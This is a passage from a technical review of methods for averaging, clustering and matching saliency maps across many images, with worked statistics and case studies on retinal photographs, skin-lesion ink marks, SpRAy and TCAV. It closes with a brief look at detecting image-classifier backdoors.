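Even when attributions don't have opposite signs, averaging them can hide different groups of images. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) built a dataset in which only feature A predicted the class for half the samples and only feature B for the other half. They trained a small network on it, computed LIME attributions for 2,000 test samples and clustered them. One cluster held 953 samples, with an importance of 0.93 for A and 0.07 for B, and the other held 1,047, with 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B. Averaging the two clusters would give 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B, which suggests a model that uses both features about equally, even though one feature has nearly all the importance in each cluster.

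*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) calls this aggregation bias and attributes it mainly to interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another. In its bike-rental example, the hour of the day affects predicted rentals differently on working and non-working days, but the overall curve doesn't show the difference. Image classifiers depend heavily on interactions, since a single pixel means little without its neighbours.

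Hidden groups can also be small. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (2023) searched for subgroups whose mean importance differs most from that of the whole dataset. In one case, the mean SHAP importance of age was 0.012 overall but 0.41 in a subgroup that was defined mainly as Asian-American and made up 4% of the data. In COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, arrests without charges were usually important for predicting reoffending, as measured by a gradient method, but were much less important in a subgroup of mostly Native American males. A search over many subgroups will turn up some large gaps by chance, so such a finding needs confirmation on records that the search didn't use.

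*RHALE* (2023) reports the spread of the individual effects as well as their mean. The spread can indicate that groups exist but doesn't identify them. Clustering can identify them, but *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) points out that clusters may be artefacts of a single fit, so it keeps only groupings that persist when the model is refitted to slightly altered data.

Averaging over classes causes a different kind of cancellation. *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (2020) computed integrated gradients for a classifier of groups and got zero everywhere after averaging over all the reference groups. The same happens with the gradients of class probabilities. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero at every input, and the average over all classes is blank whatever the network has learned.

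### Normalising and weighting the maps

Gradients also differ in size from image to image. Suppose the magnitudes in one map add up to 500 and those in each of 99 others add up to 1. In a mean-magnitude map, the large one supplies 500/599, or 83%, of the total. If the rule squares the derivatives instead, and all the maps have the same pattern, the large map's share is more than 99.9%.

Dividing each map by its own total gives all 100 maps equal weight. *Neuroanatomical and clinical factors predicting future cognitive impairment* does this for a network that estimates age from brain scans, so the values in each map add up to 1. Ibrahim and colleagues also divide magnitudes by their sum. The pooled map then shows the average share of each image's response that falls on each pixel, not the strength of the response. For example, gradients of (10, 0) and (0, 0.01) become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which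 average to (0.5, 0.5), even though the second image's score barely responds to either pixel. If saturation has removed most of an image's gradient, normalisation may give full weight to a map that is largely noise.

Rescaling each signed map to run from 0 to 1 is worse. A derivative of zero becomes 0.25 in a map that runs from −1 to 3, but 0.75 in one that runs from −3 to 1. Averaging the rescaled maps therefore mixes different zero points.

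Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that normalisation can also remove completeness. When it does, a pooled map of integrated gradients no longer adds up to the mean difference in score from the baseline.

Averaging the gradients of a probability gives more weight to images the model is uncertain about. In a two-class problem, each gradient contains the factor P_c(1 − P_c). An image on the decision boundary therefore counts as much as about 5,500 images whose winning score leads by 10, if the difference between the two classes' score gradients is equally large for each image. The average may suit someone who wants to know what decides close cases, but it describes typical members of the class poorly.

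Averaging class-score gradients avoids this factor. A researcher could also weight each gradient by the model's confidence, so that clear examples count more, but there is little reason to expect this to reduce noise. Woerl and colleagues found no correlation between the quality of ResNet18's predictions on Imagenette images and the signal-to-noise ratio of its gradients across retrained networks.

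### Which images to include

Leaving out misclassified images can change a class's average map considerably. If a pixel has a derivative of 1 in each of 90 correctly classified images and −4 in each of 10 misclassified ones, its mean is 1 over the correctly classified images and 0.5 over all 100. Reporting the −4 separately may help an auditor explain the errors.

In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. They then averaged the heat maps separately for correct and incorrect decisions in each group. All the LRP maps, including those of healthy people, explained the Alzheimer's score, so the averages were comparable. But the network was about 88% accurate on 172 test scans, so it misclassified only about 20,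 and the averages for the two kinds of error are much less certain than the others.

Researchers also select images by the model's output. *Investigation of genetic variants and causal biomarkers associated with brain aging* averaged the magnitudes of integrated gradients over the 100 samples with the youngest predicted age. The average map shows what the network relies on when it predicts a young age, but not necessarily what young brains have in common, because the selection can include older people whose age the network underestimated.

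### Signal, offset and noise

A simple statistical model shows which errors averaging can remove. For one pixel, write the derivative for image j in trained model k as

g_jk = s + b_k + e_jk

The signal s is the same for every image and every trained model. The offset b_k is the same for all images of model k but varies between models, and the noise e_jk is specific to one image in one model. Suppose the offsets and the noise average to zero and are all independent, with variances τ² and σ². The mean over n images and K models is then

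s + (1/K) Σ_k b_k + (1/(nK)) Σ_jk e_jk

The variance of an average of m independent terms is the variance of one term divided by m. There are K offsets and nK noise terms, so

Var = τ²/K + σ²/(nK)

Averaging over more images reduces only the last part of the variance. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of this variance, when the standard deviation is 1 for the offset and 4 for the noise.

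| Images | Models | Maps computed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.12 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.32 |

For a scientist who wants to estimate s, ten models with 100 images each are far better than one model with 10,000 images. An auditor wants to know how one network behaves, so b_k is part of the answer and the error is only σ/√n, or 0.4 for 100 images.

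The formula assumes that the noise is equally large in every image and independent between images, but real noise may vary in size, and images may resemble each other. Böhle and colleagues' 172 test scans came from only 60 people, so the noise probably shrinks more slowly than it would with 172 people. The signal s also includes anything that the architecture produces in every model, such as the grid from strided convolutions, so what remains after removing the offset and the noise may not be evidence.

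### Measurements of what remains

A researcher can estimate the two variances by computing maps for the same n images with each of K models. The variance between images within a model estimates σ². The variance between the models' pooled maps estimates τ² + σ²/n. If σ² were 16 and the pooled maps of 100 images had a variance of 1.16, τ² would be 1.16 − 16/100 = 1.

Existing measurements cover only parts of this. Woerl and colleagues held the image fixed and varied the model, which measures τ² + σ² without separating them. They reported a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 for ResNet18. If the signal is the same in every image, pooling 100 images would leave that ratio unchanged if all the variation is offset, and raise it to 5.9 if all of it is image-specific. Their data don't show where in this range a pooled map would fall.

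Comparing the pooled maps of different models is more direct. The review *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) describes a study that did this for identically trained Alzheimer's classifiers. The distance between average maps was about ten times smaller for gradient times input, guided back-propagation and LRP than for occlusion. But a raw distance depends on the scale of the maps, so it can't show how large the offset is compared with the signal.

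*A deep learning model for brain age prediction* averaged the magnitudes of SmoothGrad maps over a whole sample for each of four networks. Three networks gave similar patterns and the fourth was more variable. The similarity is weaker evidence of a shared signal than it seems, because averaging magnitudes does not cancel out the noise. If the same regions are noisier in every network, the pooled maps will look alike even without a common signal.

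Differences between models also seem to survive pooling in other kinds of data. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) averaged each model's attributions over patients and found that equally accurate models could point to different genes. SHAP is deterministic for its logistic regression models, so when the patients are the same, differences between the averages come from the models. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which studied models for four courses, importance scores varied widely between five models trained with different random seeds but much less between five runs of the explanation method.

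Checks that vary the images and the model together are harder to interpret. *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis* (2020) averaged saliency maps over 942 people, took the 20 highest-ranked of 400 brain regions, and counted how many recurred in averages over single cross-validation folds of about 95 people. Cross-validation normally trains a separate model for each fold, so a mismatch could come from a change in the offset between models or from averaging over fewer people.

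Some patterns persist after averaging over models. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) combined attributions from ten text models trained with different random seeds. On artificial data, the attributions showed overall preferences that random noise alone could not explain. In the formula above, these preferences would count as signal.

*Mind the Pad* (2020) averaged a traffic-light detector's internal feature maps over its entire test set, and lines caused by padding (the border of extra values that convolutional layers add around their inputs) were still visible. The lines stood out more with an all-zero image, because it contained no scene. These maps showed activations, not gradients, but the backward pass goes through the same padded layers, so gradients are likely to show similar patterns.

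In *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, the plain gradient and guided back-propagation maps of a brain-age network highlighted only areas outside the brain, both for healthy participants and for those with mild brain injuries. Integrated gradients and gradient times input instead highlighted structures known to change with age. If the area outside the brain is 0 in every scan, its derivatives can take almost any value, and they show up only in maps that don't multiply by the input, where averaging more scans wouldn't remove the pattern.

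Subtracting one class's pooled map from another's can remove an offset that both share, provided both maps use the same class score, but dividing one by the other doesn't. If the true values are 2 and 1 and the offset is 10, the difference is still 1, but the ratio falls from 2 to 12/11, or about 1.09. Subtraction also hides anything the network really uses equally in both classes.

### The mean gradient as a regression coefficient

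The signed mean has another interpretation if the images follow a Gaussian distribution. Let m be the mean image, Σ the covariance matrix of the pixels and p(x) the probability density. Differentiating a Gaussian density gives

∇p(x) = −Σ⁻¹(x − m)p(x)

The mean gradient of the score, written E[∇S], is the integral of ∇S(x)p(x). Integration by parts moves the derivative from the score to the density:

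E[∇S] = ∫ ∇S(x)p(x) dx = −∫ S(x)∇p(x) dx = Σ⁻¹ ∫ (x − m)S(x)p(x) dx

The boundary terms vanish because the density falls much faster than a network's score can grow. The last integral is the covariance of each pixel with the score, so

E[∇S] = Σ⁻¹ cov(x, S)

For standard normal inputs, the mean gradient of the score equals the covariance between the input and the score. This is Stein's identity, and it also holds for ReLU networks, whose gradient is undefined only at the boundaries between linear regions. For a single standard normal input x and the score ReLU(x), the derivative is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.5, which is also the covariance of x and ReLU(x).

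The right-hand side is the formula for linear regression, because the weights w and constant a that minimise the average of (S − a − w·x)² satisfy Σw = cov(x, S). The signed mean map therefore gives the weights of the best linear approximation to the score over the class, however nonlinear the network is.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, used the identity for Gaussian noise around one image to prove that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that fits a plain linear model converge to the same map. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) reaches the same result from the least-squares formula. Averaging gradients takes less computation than fitting the regression. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but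 slightly faster than the number of inputs for the regression.

Regression gives weight to suppressor variables, and so does the pooled map. In the earlier example, x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, where d is a disturbance that the score S = x₁ − x₂ cancels. If z and d are independent with variance 1, then

Σ = [2 1; 1 1], cov(x, S) = (1, 0), Σ⁻¹ cov(x, S) = (1, −1)

Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix gives x₂ a weight of −1, which a linear formula needs to cancel the disturbance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that, in a similar linear problem, the gradient of the best possible classifier gives a suppressor nonzero weight and is the same for every sample. Averaging these gradients therefore doesn't change the suppressor's weight.

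The covariance check that Haufe and colleagues recommend avoids this problem. Within a single class, though, the covariance shows what makes some dogs score higher than others. It may miss a feature that all dogs share and cats lack, because a feature that doesn't vary has no covariance with anything.

Real images are not Gaussian, and saturation can break the identity. Suppose a pixel is 0 in half the images and 1 in the rest, and the score rises from 0 to 1 between these values but is flat at both. The mean gradient is 0, while the regression coefficient is 1. A Gaussian distribution would include the values in between, where the score rises. The regression interpretation is therefore most useful as a warning about suppressors, and less reliable for calculating exact weights for photographs.

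### Pooling leaked gradients

Averaging can make leaked gradients useful. If images have ten blocks and the signal can appear in five of them, the classifier in the theorem by Shah and colleagues gives each image a map that marks all five, although only one contains that image's evidence. The mean-magnitude map marks the same five, and it is correct as a map of where evidence for the class may occur.

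This is an inference from the theorem, which concerns gradients at single inputs, not pooled maps. It also has a limit. A second classifier could have a gradient of 1 only on the block that contains the signal. If the signal is equally likely to be in any of the five blocks, this classifier's pooled map is 0.2 on each block. After rescaling, it is identical to the first classifier's pooled map, although only the second classifier's single-image maps are right.

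If the signal were in the first block in 80% of images and in each of the other four in 5%, the second classifier's pooled map would have a value of 0.8 in the first block and 0.05 in each of the others. A classifier that still leaked equally to all five would give an even map, which would correctly show where the signal can occur but not how often it occurs there. Someone with only the pooled map can't tell which kind of classifier produced it.

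## Matching images before pooling: position, part, cluster and concept

The usual pooling formulas combine derivatives at the same pixel across images, which makes sense only if that pixel shows the same thing in every image. This is rare in ordinary photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises ships. Its heat maps mark the wheelhouse of one ship, the sails of another and the bow of a third, but the average map marks only the centre of the image.

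Averaging maps can hide a feature that stands out in every one of them. Suppose every map has a value of 10 on a dog's ear, which covers 1% of the pixels, and a value of 1 everywhere else. If the ear always falls on the same pixels, the average there is still 10. But if it is equally likely to fall anywhere, every pixel of the average approaches 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09 as more images are added. The pooled map becomes flatter, even though the value on the ear is ten times the value elsewhere in each map.

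Researchers match images before they pool them. They can compare the same position in aligned images, the same named part wherever it appears, images whose maps look alike, or the same concept inside the network.

### Position: aligned images of the retina

Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu (2021), in *Global explainability in aligned image modalities*, keep the pixel average but restrict it to images that share a coordinate system. Brain scans share one after registration, and chest X-rays roughly share one even without it. They tested this on a public collection of 13,047 wide-angle retinal photographs, from which they kept images of healthy eyes and of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma or retinal detachment.

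They flipped all the right eyes horizontally so that the optic disc, where the optic nerve meets the retina, always lay on the same side. To check the alignment, they averaged 1,714 of the photographs. The disc was still visible in the average as one bright spot, whereas without the flip there were two discs. This check takes little work and is worth running before pooling any maps.

They then trained a ResNet18 to detect the three diseases and computed a Grad-CAM map of each disease for every image that had it. The pooled map for a disease is

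E = (1/n) Σ_i p_i E_i

where E_i is the map for image i, p_i is the probability the network gives to the disease in that image, and n is the number of images with the disease. Engelmann and colleagues call these images true positives, but the formula also includes cases the network misses, with a small weight. They found that maps for low-confidence predictions were very noisy, and they argue that such a map makes little sense anyway, because it explains a diagnosis the network did not make. Leaving out the healthy images matters most for rare diseases. Otherwise, a large number of healthy images with small weights could swamp the few real cases.

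The formula divides by n, not by the sum of the weights, so a disease that the network detects less confidently gets a fainter map. The pattern within that map stays the same, but the map has less influence on the overall map, which is a plain average of the three disease maps.

The disease maps mostly agreed with medical knowledge. The glaucoma map centred on the optic disc, as expected for a disease of the optic nerve. The map for diabetic retinopathy also centred there but spread further across the retina, and the one for retinal detachment mainly highlighted the upper right, where detachments are most common. Oddly, the glaucoma map also marked the left and right edges of the retina, and the detachment map marked a corner of the picture that shows no retina.

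Engelmann and colleagues tested whether the overall map was faithful by erasing and restoring parts of the test images, without retraining the network. They erased pixels in steps of 5%, starting with those the map ranked least important, until the image was blank. They then started from a blank image and restored the pixels in the same order. Erasing shows whether the highly ranked regions are enough for the prediction, and restoring shows whether the rest of the image contains the same information.

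They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease above one without it. The AUC on full images was 0.98 for detachment, 0.93 for diabetic retinopathy and 0.92 for glaucoma. Erasing half of each image barely lowered these values, and for glaucoma the top 5% of pixels alone gave an AUC above 0.8. During restoration, the AUC rose almost steadily, with a sharp rise for glaucoma when the disc was restored at the end.

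The least important 5% of pixels gave an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7 on their own. These pixels show no retina, so they should do no better than guessing, which gives 0.5. Something outside the eye therefore seems to be related to the diagnosis, and the network can detect it. Engelmann and colleagues did not identify it. They recommend investigating it before anyone uses such a network, but note that the network also works well with those regions erased.

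The test supports the overall map, but it has no control. A mask that kept a central patch of the same size, chosen without using the network, might have done nearly as well. The random noise that replaced erased pixels could also have affected the results, because noise covered only 5% to 40% of an image in training, so images with 95% noise were unfamiliar to the network. Because the test used only the overall map, it provides little evidence about the stray marks in the glaucoma and detachment maps.

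As with leaked gradients, the pooled map looks the same whether the response covers a whole region or moves about within it from image to image. Engelmann and colleagues suggest also computing the variance or interquartile range at each pixel.

### Named part: ink marks on skin

Doctors often draw on the skin in ink to mark where they will take a biopsy. The marks appear in different places, so a pixel average would miss them. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, instead average over whichever pixels show ink. They used 12,563 photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes, and a separate segmentation network that labels the ink. If A is the set of ink pixels in an image and g_ij is the saliency at pixel (i, j), the image's ink saliency is

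m = (1/|A|) Σ_(i,j)∈A g_ij

Averaging m over a class's validation images gives one number for the class. They also tried a second measure, the share of the most salient 2% of pixels that lie on ink. Unlike the mean, this share depends on the amount of ink, since marks covering a tenth of the image would contain about a tenth of the top pixels by chance. They applied both measures to Grad-CAM and to "competitive" gradient times input, in which the classes compete for each pixel.

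Pfau and colleagues proposed two tests of whether such numbers are valid. One is whether ink saliency tracks a known bias in the training data. In the original data, ink appeared in 48% of mole images but 76% of images of actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition, with the other classes in between. They also trained one network on a balanced set with ink in 66% of the images of every class, and another on a set with ink in every image. In both of these sets, the presence of ink is unrelated to the diagnosis, so a valid measure should show smaller differences between classes.

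With balanced data, the variance of ink saliency between classes fell from 0.007 to 0.003. The fall was not statistically significant (P = 0.33), but with seven classes the test could detect only a large change. The result also depended on the measure. For competitive gradient times input, the mean tracked the bias in every class except "other", but the share of top pixels did not track it at all.

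Pfau and colleagues also tested whether high ink saliency predicts mistakes. They ranked validation images by ink saliency and recalculated accuracy as they added images with higher saliency. Accuracy fell for diagnoses other than melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), with a rank correlation of −0.889, and rose for those two, with a correlation of 0.806. This would be expected if the network treated ink as a sign of melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, because ink would then lead to wrong answers for other diagnoses and right answers for these two. The correlations are less certain than they look, since each group of images contains all the earlier ones.

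In preliminary results on the whole validation set, two of the four combinations of saliency method and measure did not predict failure. One was the mean of competitive gradient times input, which had tracked the bias. The share of top pixels for the same method predicted failure best, although it had not tracked the bias. Because each measure did well on only one of the two tests, it is hard to recommend either.

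Pfau and colleagues got clearer evidence by intervening directly, replacing everything except the ink with the image's average colour. The network trained on the original data kept its prediction for 52% of images, while the network trained on balanced data switched to "other" for 79%. Balancing therefore seems to have changed how the network used ink, although the drop in variance doesn't establish this. It had little effect on performance, with an average AUC of 0.746 compared with 0.757.

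It is less clear why melanoma had such high ink saliency. Ink was less common in melanoma images (58%) than in images of most other classes, so its frequency alone should have made it evidence against melanoma. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink resembles dark skin pigment. The segmentation network may also sometimes label pigment as ink, which would inflate the measured ink saliency for dark lesions. Pfau and colleagues trained the network on 300 masks made by simple rules about hue and brightness. A manual review suggested that it matched human performance on 95% of images, but they had no hand-drawn masks for comparison.

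### Tables of named segments

Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that a saliency of 15 for one segment means little without another value to compare it with. They therefore compute the mean saliency of many segments in each image, such as eyes, mane and hooves, and list the means in a segment attribution table. They find the segments with DINO-X, a model that detects objects matching a text prompt. For each class, they gave it twelve segment names, which ChatGPT suggested and they edited.

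They average the signed values within each segment, then take the absolute value, so opposite values within a segment cancel, as they do in a signed mean over images. Averaging first favours segments whose pixels agree and suppresses noise, but it also hides segments with strong evidence both for and against the class. Because the absolute value comes before the average over images, you can't tell from the final number whether a segment raises or lowers the score.

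This order also favors small segments, because noise averages out less over fewer pixels. For independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the absolute value of the mean is typically about 0.08 in a segment of 100 pixels and 0.008 in one of 10,000. Watermarks and eyes are small, so their size could explain part of a high ranking.

The segmentation model won't find every segment in every image, and Hinns and Martens offer two ways to handle missing segments. Relative aggregation averages only over the images where the segment appears. Absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts the segment as zero where it is missing. The invented values below show how the choice can reverse a ranking.

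| Segment | Images where found | Mean value where found | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 20 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Eyes | 100 of 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An auditor looking for a rare shortcut needs the relative figure and the number of images behind it. Absolute aggregation shows what matters across the whole class, but it also gives higher scores to segments that the model detects easily. Hinns and Martens warn about this in their results for chihuahua photographs. Six saliency methods largely agreed on the ranking of segments, but all six used the same segmentation, and the ranking placed any undetected segment last.

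For their main test, they trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra images. In one pooled table, the watermark had a mean attribution of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. They also varied the share of training zebras with a watermark. The watermark ranked clearly high once that share reached 15%, but accuracy on clean and watermarked test images hardly differed until the share passed 25%. At 25%, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3 and the accuracy gap was 3.6 percentage points. For the network that relied most on the watermark, the rank was 1.5 and the gap was 50 points. The watermark's rank improved as the share increased, so the size of the segment can't explain the whole result.

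The accuracy test may have been a weak comparison, though. The watermark appeared only on zebras, and adding it to a zebra that the network already recognises can't make the answer more correct. Adding it to horses and counting how many the network then classified as zebras might have revealed the shortcut earlier.

Another experiment compared two networks trained to recognise actions such as climbing and diving. One saw mostly typical settings, such as rock walls for climbing, and the other saw a more varied set. As expected, the more varied training raised the importance of the person in all three classes examined and generally lowered that of the rock and water.

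The method can measure the influence only of segments that someone has named. In the zebra experiment, Hinns and Martens replaced "neck", the least influential segment, with "watermark" in the prompt. An auditor who did not suspect a watermark would have had no row for it in the table. Wrong labels and segments of the wrong size also distort the results, for instance when a segment covers a whole dog but the question concerns its ears.

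### Cluster: grouping maps that look alike

Clustering doesn't require names in advance. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heat maps of a class so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps. They tested it with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that summarises local image patterns and applies a linear classifier to the summary.

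Lapuschkin and colleagues compute an LRP map for every image of the class and shrink the maps to the same small size. Spectral clustering then builds a table W of similarities between all pairs of maps. A common version subtracts W from a diagonal matrix D that holds each map's total similarity to the others, and finds the eigenvalues of D − W. The number of eigenvalues near zero indicates the number of groups. For two pairs of maps, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The large jump after the second suggests two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such jumps and then inspect the groups.

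The horse photographs fell into four groups. The classifier responded to the horse and rider in one group, to hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and to a source tag in the other two. The tag is a line of text that appears in about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier's use of the tag was not apparent from test scores, since its average precision for horses was 80.5%, compared with 81.6% for a neural network whose maps focused on the animal.

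Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs weakened the classifier's prediction considerably but barely affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. These edits are better evidence than the clusters themselves, because LRP maps often follow the outlines of the input, so two kinds of photograph might give two kinds of map even if the classifier treats them alike.

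Manual inspection had already revealed the tag, but SpRAy also revealed a cue that looking through heat maps for all 20 classes had not. The neural network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels. The clusters for aeroplanes showed that the network was partly relying on this padding, which was usually plain blue sky. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

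SpRAy's main weakness is that it compares maps position by position. If two maps each have a single bright pixel of value 1, their squared distance is 2 whenever those pixels are in different positions, whether both mark a watermark in different corners or one marks a watermark and the other a mane. Hinns and Martens argue that a watermark whose position varies between images would therefore produce several clusters instead of one. The original experiment gives this some support, because the two groups for the source tag differed only in whether the photographs were portrait or landscape.

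Later work has kept the approach and changed some of the steps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scales it up by plotting the intermediate coordinates from spectral clustering in two dimensions, so that a person can look for groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied SpRAy to handwritten zeros, half of them red and half white, and found two distinct clusters, one for classification by colour and one for classification by shape. This is an easy case because the digits share a common frame and the shortcut affects half the images. The study also notes that Lapuschkin and colleagues never explained why they chose spectral clustering over other techniques.

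### Concept: directions inside the network

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, test concepts instead of pixels. They use TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) to check whether a concept such as "striped" tends to raise the score of a class such as "zebra". The user defines the concept with example images, which need not come from the training data. In some cases, 30 images were enough.

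The program runs the examples and a set of random images through the network and records the activations at one layer. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, rescaled to length 1, gives the direction of the concept. For each image x of the class, the sensitivity to the concept is the derivative of the class score in that direction:

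S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

where ∇h is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. In a layer with two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8), a zebra photograph with a gradient of (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and counts towards the score. One with a gradient of (1, −1) has a sensitivity of −0.2 and does not. This is the share of positive signs from the previous section, with a concept in place of a pixel.

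A high score can arise by chance. Random images also yield a direction, and if the gradients of all zebra photographs are similar, any direction will give a score close to 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new sets of random images, typically 500 times. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, and halve the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer, this removed a misleading high score for "dotted" in zebras.

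The test can show that a score is consistent, but not that the concept is important. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean over 500 runs has a standard error of 0.0045, so even a mean of 0.52 would pass easily. All the runs also use the same concept images, so if the photographs of striped objects mostly show fabric, repeating the test won't separate stripes from fabric.

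Kim and colleagues checked the method against an approximately known answer by training four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were correct more often in some training sets than in others. They estimated how much each network relied on the picture from its accuracy on pictures without captions. All the networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the networks' reliance on the picture varied, and the scores varied with it.

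They also showed 50 online workers integrated gradients and SmoothGrad saliency maps for two of these networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were. The workers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This is a good argument against judging a whole class by looking at a few maps. It doesn't show that TCAV is better than a pooled map, because each worker judged four images at a time by eye and nobody combined the maps numerically.

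De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, point out that counting signs discards magnitude. "Grass" and "dimples" could have the same score for golf balls even if one contributed far more to the prediction. The score also doesn't show where in an image the network detects the concept, so a user can't easily check that the direction represents the intended concept. Their method applies integrated gradients to a layer's activations, gives more weight to channels that respond to the concept, and adds up the result over the places where the concept appears. Averaging these values over 200 zebra photographs, for example, gives the concept's average attribution for the zebra class. But the method keeps only positive attributions, so it can't show that a concept counts against a class.

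De Santis and colleagues also compute the concept direction by subtracting the mean activation of the random images from that of the concept examples, instead of training a classifier. They cite earlier evidence that this gives more consistent directions. It also helps with suppressor variables. If the activations are x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, as in the earlier example, and z is the concept, a linear classifier gives the direction (1, −1), while the difference of means gives (1, 0). Suppose a class score depends only on x₂, which the concept doesn't affect. The classifier's direction wrongly implies that the concept lowers the score, while the difference of means correctly gives a sensitivity of zero.

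### How stable the concept score is

As the number of random images, N, grows, the variance of the concept direction falls in proportion to 1/N. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first but then levelled off, in experiments on striped, zigzagged and dotted textures in ImageNet. The paper attributes the plateau to borderline images, whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero. Even when the program has estimated the direction precisely, a tiny change in it can reverse the sign of the sensitivity for these images.

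Suppose 60% of a class's images have clearly positive sensitivity, 20% clearly negative and 20% exactly on the border. If the borderline images all change sign together, the TCAV score will be 0.6 in half the runs and 0.8 in the rest. Its standard deviation will be 0.1, and using more random images will not reduce it. *α-TCAV* (2026) likewise warns that the 1/N rule for concept directions does not necessarily apply to TCAV scores.

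The problem comes from counting signs. The average of S(x) over the class is the mean gradient multiplied by v, so its variance does shrink along with the variance of v. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could use magnitudes, but they chose the share of positive signs because it is easy to interpret. Averaging has its own drawback, because positive and negative values can cancel.

### Accumulating gradients instead of averaging maps

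All these methods start with gradients or maps at fixed images and pool them once. Akhtar and Jalwana, in *Rethinking Interpretation* (2023), instead build a single picture for a class by pooling gradients repeatedly and changing the images between rounds. They call the result input-agnostic saliency because it doesn't belong to any one image, although the procedure still needs a sample of images.

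It starts with a black picture ν and repeats the following steps 650 times:

1. Draw 128 images and subtract ν from each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the chosen class at each altered image, and average the gradients.
3. Combine this average with those of earlier rounds and rescale the result to length 1.
4. Add the result to ν or subtract it, whichever makes the network favour the class more across the batch.
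5. Shrink ν if its overall size exceeds a limit.

The size limit prevents a few extreme pixels from producing the whole effect and encourages larger patterns. A refinement stage then suppresses the parts of ν to which the network's convolutional layers respond weakly, and the whole cycle runs twice.

Alignment matters less here because the procedure searches for one pattern that pushes many different images towards the class, and it can place that pattern anywhere. It doesn't look for the class's features in the sampled images, and in this respect it is closer to class-score maximisation than to a pooled map. It can show which pattern the network associates with "castle", but not how often or where that pattern appears in real photographs of castles.

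Akhtar and Jalwana generated ten pictures for each of ten ImageNet classes and tested whether networks could recognise them. With ten classes, their score can range from 0.1 to 1.

| Network used to make the pictures | Tested on VGG-16 | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The scores of 0.99 are unsurprising because the procedure designed those pictures for the same network that classified them. Recognition by other networks is better evidence that the patterns are not quirks of one model, but that test was easy because it had only ten classes.

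The most practical experiment tested backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. Akhtar and Jalwana trained three VGG-16 networks with visible triggers. In one, a Nike logo made the network label any image as a castle, and the pictures for "castle" contained recognisable traces of the logo. A pooled map of ordinary castle photographs would have been less likely to reveal the backdoor, because those photographs don't contain the logo. However, the researchers judged the traces by eye and already knew what to look for. An auditor who didn't know the target class would have to make a picture for every class. At about 19 minutes per picture for VGG-16, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take around 13 days on one graphics card.

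## Pooled attributions tested where the answer is known

The researchers who proposed ways of pooling maps have mostly tested them themselves, often with artefacts they had planted. Most independent tests of attribution methods score each image's map separately and then average the scores, which can give a very different result from pooling the maps first and scoring the pooled map.

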